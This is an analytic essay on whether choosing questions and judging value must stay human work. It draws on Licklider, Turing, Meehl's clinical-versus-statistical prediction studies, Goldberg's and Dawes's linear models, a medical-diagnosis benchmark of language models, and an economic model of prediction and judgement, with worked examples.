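# The claim that humans set the questions and judge value while machines compute

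## The claim and three things it can mean

A common view of intellectual work is that people choose the questions and judge what is good, while machines do the calculating in between. Engineers, economists and lawyers have relied on some version of this view, and AI laboratories now describe their own work in similar terms. Many who accept it add that nobody will ever automate the human part.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave the clearest early statement of the claim in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which proposed a partnership in which a person and a computer would work on a problem together in real time. People would set the goals, supply the motivation, form hypotheses, ask questions, define the criteria, evaluate what the machine produced, and deal with rare situations for which nobody had written a routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against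 data, run simulations, transform figures, plot graphs, and generally do the clerical work that fills the time between decisions. It could also make "elementary evaluations" of a proposed course of action where there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis.

Licklider backed the proposal with a record he kept in the spring and summer of 1957 of what he did in the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant to plot them. He once needed to compare six experimental results on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures before he could see the answer, which then took a few seconds. The record covers only one person, and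 Licklider admitted that the sample was inadequate.

More important for the division of labour, Licklider also noticed that his choices of what to attempt had depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on whether the clerical work was feasible. If that is typical, even a machine that only plots graphs will change which questions people ask. Licklider wanted this to happen. One of his two main aims was to have computers help formulate problems, because he thought people could not formulate some problems without them.

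Licklider did not expect his list of human tasks to be permanent. People would supply the goals, he wrote, "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede thinking in the distant future to machines alone. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership between people and computers, which left fifteen to use it, but he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

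### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The suggestion of a permanent limit goes back to the Analytical Engine, the first design for a general-purpose computer, which Charles Babbage planned in the 1830s and never completed. In *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea divided mathematical work into a mechanical part, which a machine can do because it follows invariable laws, and a part that needs reasoning. Ada Lovelace translated his memoir into English and added long notes. In one, she wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. She was writing about one machine and warning readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers, but later writers turned her remark into a general thesis about computers.

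The British mathematician Alan Turing gave several replies to that thesis in the paper that proposed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers (Turing, 1950). He argued that Lovelace had evidence about only one machine, the Analytical Engine. She had no reason to think it could originate anything, but that didn't show that no machine could. He also pointed out that the engine was a universal computer. If a machine of the same general type (one that moves between distinct states) could think for itself, the engine could imitate it, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program.

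Turing also considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him because he worked out what to expect of them hastily and got it wrong. He traced the objection to a mistaken assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. If that were true, merely working out consequences would have no value, and a machine that did it could teach us nothing.

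This is a good reply to the charge that machines only return what people put in. It is a weaker reply to the worry about who chooses the questions, because a person can be astonished by the answer to a question he set himself. Turing's more ambitious reply was the learning machine. He proposed building something like a child's mind and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, and he expected that its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it. But someone other than the machine still decides what counts as success. Turing compared the process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and he described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion".

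### Choosing the question, fixing the criterion, judging the result

The human half of the work contains several tasks, and a machine might take over one and leave the others. Question-setting is choosing which problem to work on, before anyone considers a method or an answer. The criterion is the standard for what counts as a good answer or result. Judging is deciding how well a particular result meets that standard. When everyone accepts a measurement, such as a stopwatch time in a race, judging is close to calculation. The disputed cases are qualitative value judgements, which are verdicts on how good, important, fair or beautiful something is when no agreed measurement can settle the matter.

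Suppose a company wants someone to run its customer service desk. Someone has decided that the question is whom to hire, rather than why the last three managers left. Someone also has to decide whether a good manager is one who cuts waiting times or one whose staff stay. Then someone reads 300 applications and picks the best. A program that ranks the applications takes over much of the judging but none of the question-setting. Whether it also sets the criterion depends on how it works. If the programmers told it to look for ten years' experience, people set the criterion. If it worked out from past records which kinds of applicant went on to keep their staff, people set a broad criterion and the program derived a narrower one.

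A mistake in the criterion can ruin a result even when the machine does everything else perfectly. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave two examples in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). In the first, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the second, a machine learns military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. In both cases a person set the goal and the machine met it, so leaving the criterion to people doesn't guarantee a good one.

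In practice, the tasks also overlap, because people often judge before they can state a standard. An interviewer may know which applicant she prefers but struggle to explain why. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long survey of early AI research for *Fortune*, quotes the researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser as saying that people often do not know on what basis they sort what they see. In 1964 that looked like a serious barrier, because programmers had to write out every rule in detail. Burck observed that anyone who wanted a computer to write like Shakespeare would first have to settle exactly what makes Shakespeare good. A machine that does not need written rules would not face this barrier.

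### Capability, comparison and authority

When someone says that judging value is a job for people, the sentence can carry at least three different claims.

- The capability claim: machines cannot set questions or judge value.
- The comparative claim: people at present do these things better or more cheaply than machines.
- The authority claim: people ought to make these decisions however well machines could make them.

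One clear case of a machine doing what the capability claim says it cannot do would defeat the claim, but it is hard to agree on what would count as a clear case. Turing listed things that people had said machines would never do, including having initiative, telling right from wrong and doing something really new. He remarked that describing a method by which a machine could do one of them makes little impression, because people find any mechanical method "rather base". Anyone who makes the capability claim should therefore say in advance what performance would change their mind, because otherwise no result can count against it. Failures support the claim less than they seem to. Turing thought that most statements about what machines could never do were generalisations from the machines people happened to have seen, and a machine that fails today is evidence mainly about machines like it.

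Qualitative value judgements are a further difficulty because, by definition, there is no agreed measurement to check the machine's verdicts against. A researcher can compare them with experts' verdicts, although this doesn't establish whether the machine is right. Even as a measure of agreement, if a machine matches an expert 70 per cent of the time, that means little until we know how often two experts agree with each other.

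The comparative claim is easier to test. Researchers give people and machines the same task, score both and measure the resources each uses. The result holds for the task and machines tested, and it can go out of date quickly. Most of what Licklider wrote is comparative. He thought that computers would recognise patterns and relevance as much as they profitably could, but would remain clearly secondary to people in this work for the time being.

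Test scores bear less directly on the authority claim, because it can hold even if the machine is better. Arguing against it takes a different kind of reason, such as that insisting on a human decision harms the people affected. In the hiring case, a manager might accept that the program picks better staff than she does, by the company's own standard, and still hold that a person should decide, perhaps because she thinks the company owes rejected applicants an explanation from someone who can answer for the decision. She can consistently give up the capability and comparative claims and keep the authority claim. Her colleague might take the reverse position, believing that no program can judge character but being content to let one fill a two-week temporary post because the stakes are low and reading 300 applications is expensive.

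Burck's article shows how easily these claims merge. He distinguished the fear that computers will surpass human intelligence from the fear that people, charmed by neat and decisive output, will abdicate their "capacity and obligation" to make important decisions. Then he wrote that the second fear would be academic if machines did surpass us, since their judgements would be superior too. This follows only if the better judge is always entitled to decide, which the authority claim denies. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum later built a book around that denial.

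But some who want people to decide are not making the full authority claim. Neisser, in Burck's account, objected to computers making social, military and moral decisions because their intelligence was "shallowly motivated", while the standards for a good decision in those areas were as subtle as human thinking. If machines really thought as men do, he added, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear men. His objection is to what machines lack, so it could stop applying if they improved. The manager's objection would still apply, because it rests on what the company owes an applicant.

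Surveys find both sorts of objection among the public. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked Americans about 940 occupations. Their abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), distinguishes concerns about performance, which fade as the technology improves, from objections of principle, which persist regardless of capability. According to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, the 2,357 respondents accepted automation for about 30 per cent of the occupations as things stand, and for 58 per cent when asked to imagine AI that was better and cheaper than a person. So resistance gave way for more than a quarter of occupations once performance was no longer in doubt, but persisted for some 42 per cent. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a pair of studies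 covering four uses of AI, similarly reports that most participants did not oppose AI, but that most of those who did expected to keep their view even if AI proved beneficial.

These answers show that many people's objections are not predictions about performance, so a benchmark result will not remove them. But the questions were hypothetical, and people may feel differently when the better and cheaper machine arrives. The answers are also evidence only of what people believe, so they can't settle whether the belief is correct.

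The authority claim has a factual weak point, which is that giving people the final decision achieves little if they cannot exercise it. Wiener wrote in 1960 that a machine may be open to human criticism in theory but work so fast that the criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". If the hiring manager signs the program's list each morning without reading it, the program makes the decision, even though she has the authority on paper. Evidence that this happens can count heavily against a particular arrangement for human control, but it would not prove that a person shouldn't decide.

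### Means and final ends

A machine can choose many questions without choosing what the work is for. We want some things as a means to something else, and others, which philosophers call final ends, for their own sake. We can tell them apart by asking whether we would still want something if the further goal were gone. A woman who wants a train ticket to visit her sister will stop wanting it if her sister comes to her.

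Early AI programs already chose the means to a goal. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote in the late 1950s, broke a problem into subproblems and solved those before returning to the larger one. Licklider wrote that instructions to computers specify courses of action, while instructions to human beings specify goals. He expected that computers would eventually devise their own procedures for reaching a stated goal.

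Wiener and the IBM researcher Arthur Samuel drew opposite lessons from a checkers program of this kind. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility. A learning program also looks back over past games, works out which weighting is associated with winning, and plays on with the new weights. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of learning, such programs could beat the people who had programmed them. He concluded that their makers no longer had fully effective control of them and that they showed originality even in the detail of their strategy. Four months later, in the same journal, Samuel denied that a machine has a will of any kind. In a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints, he wrote that a machine's apparent intentions are those of the programmer or "subsidiary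 intentions derived from these".

Both descriptions fit the checkers program. It set its own standard for a good move, which its programmers had not foreseen, but that standard served the goal of winning, which they had chosen. The disagreement is over how much it matters that the program's standard was "subsidiary" to their goal. Samuel treated this as decisive. Yet if a question doesn't count as one's own because it serves someone else's goal, then a doctoral student who works on her supervisor's project has not set her own questions either. Turing made a similar point about originality when he asked who can be certain that his original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching.

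It seems better to treat this as a matter of degree and ask how much the given goal leaves open. The goal of winning at checkers leaves very little open except the weights. If people ask a program to find a treatment for malaria, they leave it thousands of choices about which proteins and compounds to study, but they have already decided that malaria comes first. If they ask it to do something useful in medicine, they leave that decision open too. A program that then picks malaria over arthritis has judged what matters with no guidance beyond the word "useful".

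## Clinical judgement against statistical formulas

Since the 1950s, psychologists have directly tested part of the role this claim gives to humans by comparing experts' judgements with those of statistical formulas. The questions in these tests are narrow, such as whether a patient is psychotic or neurotic, or whether a student will do well in graduate school. Someone other than the expert chooses the question, and the answers are checked against a record of what happened. The expert only has to weigh the evidence about one person, but many clinicians thought no formula could match their skill at this.

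In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, contrasted two ways of combining the same information. In the clinical method, somebody thinks the case over, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical or mechanical method, a fixed rule such as an equation turns the information into a prediction, so the same information always gives the same answer. "Clinical" covers the judgement of an admissions tutor or a loan officer as well as a doctor's. The contrast applies only to combining information, not collecting it, so an interviewer's impression can go into the formula if she writes it down as a rating. Some critics thought the contrast was artificial, but *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with showing that it was a real problem.

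Meehl had only about 20 studies to go on. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later reported that the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in every one. Meehl had at first counted one study as a win for the clinicians, but it should have been a tie.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two performed about equally well. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface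 in which Meehl put the clinicians' share at no more than 5 per cent.

Formulas often only matched the experts, but even a tie counts against an expert who takes an hour over a case that a clerk with an equation could finish in a minute. The comparative claim was already doubtful for combining evidence about a person before anyone needed a computer to test it.

### A formula made from the clinician's own judgements

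An ordinary statistical rule needs past cases with known outcomes, which are often unavailable. For example, a psychologist who answers calls at a suicide prevention centre only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether anything could improve her forecasts without that information. He proposed fitting a formula to her own judgements and then using the formula in her place.

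Goldberg tested the idea on data that Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics on 861 psychiatric patients, whom doctors had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient had 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire, and 29 clinical psychologists had rated every set of scores on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced her ratings, and these weights formed his model of her judgement. He used the true diagnoses only after building the models, to see whether each psychologist or her model had come closer to them.

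Goldberg measured accuracy by correlation, where 0 means no relation to the true diagnosis and 1 means a perfect one. The typical psychologist's correlation was .28 and the typical model's was .31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. When he built the models from a tenth of the cases and compared them with the psychologists on the other nine tenths, the models were still more accurate 72 per cent of the time.

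The gain is small, but any gain is surprising because everything in the model came from the psychologist. Goldberg attributes it to human inconsistency. People get bored, tired or distracted, and may rate the same patient differently on two occasions. This random variation can only make the ratings less accurate. The regression keeps the general policy behind the ratings and drops the variation.

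It also drops anything useful in the ratings that a weighted sum can't express, such as a sound hunch that two scores mean something only in combination. Goldberg's equation puts both effects side by side:

model's accuracy − clinician's accuracy = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ is how well the clinician's model reproduces her ratings. G is the correlation between her model's predictions and those of the best weighted sum. C is the correlation between the part of her ratings that her model misses and the part of the diagnosis that the best weighted sum misses. If C is above zero, she has noticed something that helps predict the diagnosis and that no weighted sum captures.

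Across all the patients, the averages were G = .68, Rₑ = .46, Rₛ = .77 and C = .08. With these values, the first half of the equation, the benefit of consistency, is about .07, and the second half, the loss from leaving out the clinician's extra insight, is about .05. The clinicians did see something in the scores that the formula missed, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than this insight raised it.

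Another of Goldberg's results supports this explanation. He averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which cancels most of the random variation, and the average reached .35. A model of the average had little inconsistency left to remove, and it did slightly worse, at .33.

### Equal weights

If a model of a mediocre judge beats the judge, the exact weights may not matter much. The psychologist Dawes tested this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He called a linear model "proper" if its weights were chosen to fit the outcome as closely as possible, and "improper" if they were set any other way, such as by modelling a judge or making them all equal. He and Bernard Corrigan also drew weights at random, 10,000 sets for each study, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against. The table gives the correlations with the outcome in four of the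 studies he reported.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students in Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

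Random weights did about as well as the judges' models or better. This makes Goldberg's result less impressive, since it suggests that a model of an expert works mostly because it is a consistent weighted sum, not because the expert's weights are especially good. Equal weights beat the judges in every study. They also beat regression in three of the four, because regression needs a lot of data, which Dawes put at 15 or 20 cases for each cue. Regression won easily in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and only 11 scores. The last row needs some caution because the figure for the judges, an admissions committee, comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

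In an invented example, the company that wants a customer service manager has two finalists, Ana and Ben, and three cues for each. If the company added the raw numbers, a test marked in hundreds would outweigh a rating out of five. So it first standardises each cue by subtracting the average for all applicants and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the applicants' scores are spread.

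| Cue | Average | Standard deviation | Ana | Ben | Ana, standardised | Ben, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work test | 500 | 100 | 550 | 600 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Referees' rating | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 3.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Years of experience | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | | | 562.25 | 607.5 | **+2.5** | **+0.5** |

Ben wins on the raw numbers only because of the units. With equal weights on the standardised scores, Ana wins 2.5 to 0.5. If the company gives the test twice the weight of each other cue, she still wins, 3.0 to 1.5. Ben overtakes her only if the test counts more than five times as much as each of the others. Getting a cue's direction wrong matters more than misjudging its weight. If experienced managers do worse in this job, experience should count against an applicant, and Ana and Ben tie at 1.5.

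Dawes wanted to use such formulas even where no one can measure the outcome. Graduate schools would like to admit people who will flourish in the profession, but nobody has defined flourishing precisely, and it would take 20 years or more to see who had flourished. He suggested adding up cues that are almost certainly positively related to flourishing, such as test scores, past grades and letters of recommendation. This uses the formula to make qualitative value judgements, where the evidence for it is indirect. Goldberg thought it reasonable to assume that findings from cases where researchers could check the answers would also hold where they couldn't. That may be right, but nobody can confirm it without measuring the outcome.

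### Choosing the cues

Someone still had to decide that the company should look at tests, referees and experience, and that more of each is better. Dawes thought that people, and especially experts, are good at choosing which information matters and recording it in a usable form, but bad at combining it. He wrote that a linear model cannot replace the expert in deciding "what to look for".

His best evidence is a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients who died of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors examined biopsies, recorded features of each and then rated the overall severity of the disease. These ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. But when Einhorn put the features that the same doctors had recorded into a regression, they did predict survival, which showed that the doctors had noticed useful features but had not combined them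 well.

Dawes also described a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one. Supporters said it was better at stopping an attacker, opponents said it caused worse injuries, and each side brought its own ballistics experts. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the value judgements from the factual ones. They asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do, which gave three dimensions: stopping someone from firing back, seriously injuring them and harming bystanders. They asked the ballistics experts only to rate bullets on each dimension. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on how much each dimension mattered, Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped people better than the standard one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

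In this case people supplied both the criterion and the cues, and the rest was arithmetic. But choosing equal weights was also a decision about how much injury to accept for a given gain in stopping power. The disputants happened to find that tradeoff acceptable, partly because the chosen bullet improved on the old one in both respects.

Dawes's claim that people must choose the cues and formulas should combine them is narrower than Licklider's, which also gave people the goals and hypotheses. Researchers have tested half of Dawes's claim, and many studies show that people are poor at combining cues. The studies didn't test whether machines can choose cues, because a fair comparison required giving the expert and the formula the same list, which a person had always drawn up. The formulas of 1979 could not propose new cues, so Dawes was right about them, but we can conclude little from his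 evidence about a machine that can.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for keeping a person involved. In his example, a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would see at once that the broken leg outweighs everything else, and would abandon the formula's prediction. Broken legs are too rare for past data to give them a weight, and whoever wrote the formula probably never thought of them.

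The example is convincing, but it shows only that overriding a formula can help. Overrides help on the whole only if people spot the real exceptions and leave alone the cases that merely look exceptional. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Science* in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones. In 2018, the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found a similar pattern in hiring. At 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs, the managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with worse hires on average.

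A plausible reason is that most exceptions are less clear-cut than a broken leg. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and a broken leg will almost certainly prevent an evening out. A manager who overrides the test because an applicant seemed unusually driven may have misread him, or may overestimate how much drive matters. It makes sense to allow overrides for facts that are easy to check and have a nearly certain effect, and to be much stricter about impressions like the manager's.

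People also notice a formula's mistakes more readily than their own. Dawes reported that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made "obvious errors", although neither he nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who did better. Staff rarely count clinicians' errors for comparison.

Dawes also had a moral argument against exceptions. At a fair in Los Angeles, he overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview, which she called "horribly unfair". He replied that an interview wouldn't have told the department what she was like either. With a fixed number of places, admitting someone with a low score because of a special talent means turning away someone with a higher score, who might have an equal talent that nobody looked for.

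Dawes's view directly challenges the authority claim, since he thought that insisting on human judgement cheats the people it is supposed to respect. His argument works well against the view that a personal decision is kinder, but less well against a hiring manager who thinks the company owes rejected applicants an explanation. She could let the formula choose and still insist on signing the rejection letters, provided she has checked the formula and is willing to defend it.

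### Language models that choose their own tests

A language model can choose its own cues by asking for any fact that people can put into words, which Dawes thought only an expert could do. Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat, and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, who hasn't improved on antimicrobial drugs. At each step, the doctor or model can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model holds the full case file and releases a finding only in answer to a specific request. If the patient's real doctors never ran the requested test, the second model invents a plausible result, because replying "not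 available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

A group of British and American physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, got 20 per cent of the diagnoses right and spent an average of $2,963 a case on visits and tests. OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6 per cent right but spent $7,850 a case. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One picks the tests that best separate the leading hypotheses, and another vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much. Running on o3, MAI-DxO got 79.9 per cent right for $2,397 a case, less than the physicians spent, so the machines' lead didn't come simply from ordering more tests.

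This test doesn't reliably show how large the models' lead would be in ordinary medicine. Microsoft was testing its own product, and the journal publishes these cases because they are hard. The physicians were generalists working without search engines or reference material, whereas in practice they would look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. Another language model graded the answers, although doctors who checked a sample mostly agreed with its grades. Even with a large allowance for these limitations, models that chose their own questions and tests did far better than experienced doctors who chose theirs, which is strong evidence against the idea that only an expert can know what to look for. On the separate question of whether such models help doctors, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians and found both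 effects named in its title.

Humans still did some of the work that Dawes assigned to them in this test. The findings came from a published file, so doctors had already examined the patients, read the scans and described what they saw, much as Einhorn's doctors did with the biopsies. The models also chose among tests that medicine already has. Goldberg thought that once a formula combines the cues, a person's proper job is to discover new ones, and the benchmark did not require this.

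People also decided how to trade accuracy against money. In its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5 per cent of the cases correctly at $7,184 per case. Each additional correct diagnosis, compared with the cheaper setting, cost roughly $85,000. Someone has to decide whether one more correct diagnosis is worth that much.

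## The economists' model of prediction and judgement

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), the University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb ask what happens to human work when machines make prediction cheap. They define prediction as using known information to generate new information, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Judgement is the effort of finding out what each action would be worth in each situation that might arise, which includes putting a value on one more correct diagnosis.

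These definitions class some of what is ordinarily called judgement as prediction, the mechanical half of the work. The psychologists who rated Meehl's patients were predicting, because they were filling in a missing fact about each patient. Judgement would be working out how much harm it does to treat a neurotic patient for psychosis, or to miss a real psychosis. The economists' example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. A machine can estimate the chance of fraud, but the bank also needs to know what it loses by approving a fraudulent payment and by turning away an honest customer.

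Economists call two things complements if having more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if having more of one lowers the other's value. Spreadsheets were a substitute for bookkeepers who recalculated accounts by hand, but they complemented the other skills of accountants and analysts, who became far more productive. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that judgement usually complements prediction. If so, cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable, and this means human judgement if only people can judge.

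### Deciding with and without each aid

The model has two possible states of the world and two actions. The safe action always has the same payoff, S. The risky action has either a high payoff, R, or a low one, r, and the decision-maker doesn't know in advance which payoff goes with which state. She uses prediction to learn which state will occur and judgement to learn the risky action's payoff in a given state.

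In an invented example, Leila values her job at 5 on a scale of her own, and a company offers her another one abroad. The company is equally likely to send her to Oslo or Lisbon, and she has to answer before it tells her which. For each city, there is an even chance that she would love living there (worth 12 to her) and an even chance that she would be miserable (worth −4). Staying is the safe action, accepting is the risky one, and the city is the state.

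With neither aid, accepting is worth 4 on average, so she stays and gets 5. A reliable forecast of the city doesn't help by itself. If she learns it will be Oslo, she still has an even chance of loving or hating it, so she stays and again gets 5.

Suppose instead that she works out how she would feel about both cities but has no forecast. A quarter of the time she would love both, so she accepts and gets 12. Half the time she would love only one, and accepting would get her 4 on average, so she stays and gets 5. The remaining quarter of the time she would hate both, so she also stays. Her expected payoff is ¼ × 12 + ¾ × 5 = 6.75.

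With both aids, she accepts whenever she would love the city the forecast names, which happens half the time. Her expected payoff is ½ × 12 + ½ × 5 = 8.5. Prediction therefore adds nothing to her expected payoff without judgement and 1.75 with it. Judgement adds 1.75 without prediction and 3.5 with it.

The same results hold more generally. If v is the chance that the risky action pays R in a given state, judgement alone gives v²R + (1 − v²)S, and prediction and judgement together give vR + (1 − v)S. These formulas rely on two assumptions, which Leila's case meets. The risky action must not be worth taking on average, or when the decision-maker knows it is good in one state and bad in the other but can't tell which state will occur.

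### When judgement takes time

Leila has so far found out what she likes at no cost. In the model, judgement takes time. In each period that the decision-maker spends thinking about a state, she has a chance λ of working out what the risky action would pay there. Each period of delay multiplies the eventual payoff by δ, a number below 1. The share of the payoff that survives the wait, on average, is

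λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

If Leila has an even chance of making up her mind about a city each week, and each week's delay reduces the payoff by a tenth, the share is 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.91. This share measures the quality of judgement and equals 1 when judgement is instant. The table gives Leila's best expected payoff at several values of this share.

| Quality of judgement | Without prediction | With prediction | Value of prediction |
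|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 5.00 | 5.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 5.20 | 6.80 | 1.60 |
| 0.94 | 6.11 | 7.99 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 6.75 | 8.50 | 1.75 |

Below about 0.59, thinking isn't worth the effort, so Leila stays where she is and the forecast has no value to her. Above that, the forecast becomes more valuable as her judgement improves, partly because she doesn't have to think about a city she won't be sent to. This illustrates Agrawal and colleagues' conclusion that prediction and judgement are generally complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult.

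Their formal result also has an upper limit, which that summary leaves out. In Leila's case, the value of prediction rises with the quality of her judgement until that quality reaches about 0.94, and then falls. Above that point she judges quickly enough that, without a forecast, she will think about one city and, if she likes it, go on to the other, so any further improvement in her judgement saves her time twice. With a forecast she thinks about only one city, so the improvement saves her time once. Prediction and judgement are then substitutes at the margin, although the forecast is still worth far more to her than to someone with no judgement.

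### Many possible states

Real decisions usually involve more than two states. In the extended version of the model, a machine can identify some states exactly, but when none of those will occur, it can predict only that one of the others will. The decision-maker judges the states the machine can identify and takes the safe action in the rest, because working through all of them isn't worth her time.

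Suppose the company has ten offices, all equally likely, and the forecast can identify four of them. If judging a city the forecast names costs nothing, Leila's expected payoff is 0.4 × 8.5 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.4. If the forecast improves to identify seven, her payoff rises to 7.45, and she uses her judgement more often. But if the company grows to twenty offices and the forecast still identifies only four, her payoff falls to 5.7. Better prediction makes judgement more valuable, while greater complexity by itself makes both prediction and judgement less valuable.

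This gain in the value of judgement doesn't necessarily go to people. When a state is common, somebody has probably already judged which action is best, and a programmer can encode that judgement in the machine. The economists argue that self-driving cars are possible because it is fairly easy to describe what a car should do once it has identified what is around it. When nobody can identify the state, a machine can take the default action as well as a person can. This leaves people with the states that a machine can identify but for which nobody has written down the best action.

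So the effect of better prediction depends heavily on whether it leads to automated decisions. If a machine learns to identify three more states and nobody knows what to do in them, people have more judging to do. But if programmers can also specify the right action for each state, people have no more to do than before. The economists add that greater use of human judgement may give firms a reason to study and program it. They also question the common belief that people will keep the most complex tasks, since a machine can easily follow a rule of thumb when nobody has anything better.

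### A machine that imitates the judgement

The arithmetic does not require a person to supply the judgement. Suppose a program has studied Leila's past choices of flats, holidays and friends, and can tell with 90 per cent accuracy whether she would love a given city. When it indicates that she would love the city named in the forecast, accepting is worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−4) = 10.4 on average, so she accepts. When it indicates that she would hate it, she stays and gets 5. These cases are equally likely, so her expected payoff is 7.7.

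| Source of judgement | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Program with 90 per cent accuracy | 6.35 | 7.7 |
| Perfect human judgement | 6.75 | 8.5 |

The program's judgement also complements prediction, since the forecast is worth 1.35 to someone who relies on the program. Perfect human judgement was worth 3.5 when there was no alternative, but it is now worth only 0.8 more than the program's. If Leila would lose more than 0.8 by thinking the move over properly, she does better to follow the program. In this model, judgement can be valuable whether a human or a program supplies it.

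Agrawal and colleagues say in a footnote that, if readers take the results as a claim about people's comparative advantage, "we assume that only humans can do judgment". They thought this reasonable because, outside simple experiments, no AI at the time could work out what a person valued. The argument that cheap prediction will make human judgement more valuable therefore depends on a limit of AI that can change.

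Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that whenever a person overrules a machine because of a cost it missed, that decision becomes data the machine can learn from. With enough such decisions, it may learn to predict when the cost arises, and prediction then replaces judgement. A firm could even arrange its work to give the machine as many examples as possible.

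The economists gave three limits to this. Workers who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training. Some events, such as presidential elections, happen too rarely to provide enough examples. And people may refuse to share the information the machine needs. The first and third limits concern what people will allow, so they give little support to the claim that machines can't judge. Rarity is a serious obstacle for a program that learns only from records of the same decision, but less so for a language model, which has also learned from what people have written about other decisions.

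The 2018 paper also acknowledges that human judgement has biases, although the model treats it as accurate. If Leila judges her own tastes correctly only 85 per cent of the time, her expected payoff is 7.3, lower than the program's 7.7. A program that learned from her choices could plausibly outperform her, as Goldberg's formulas outperformed most of the psychologists they imitated.

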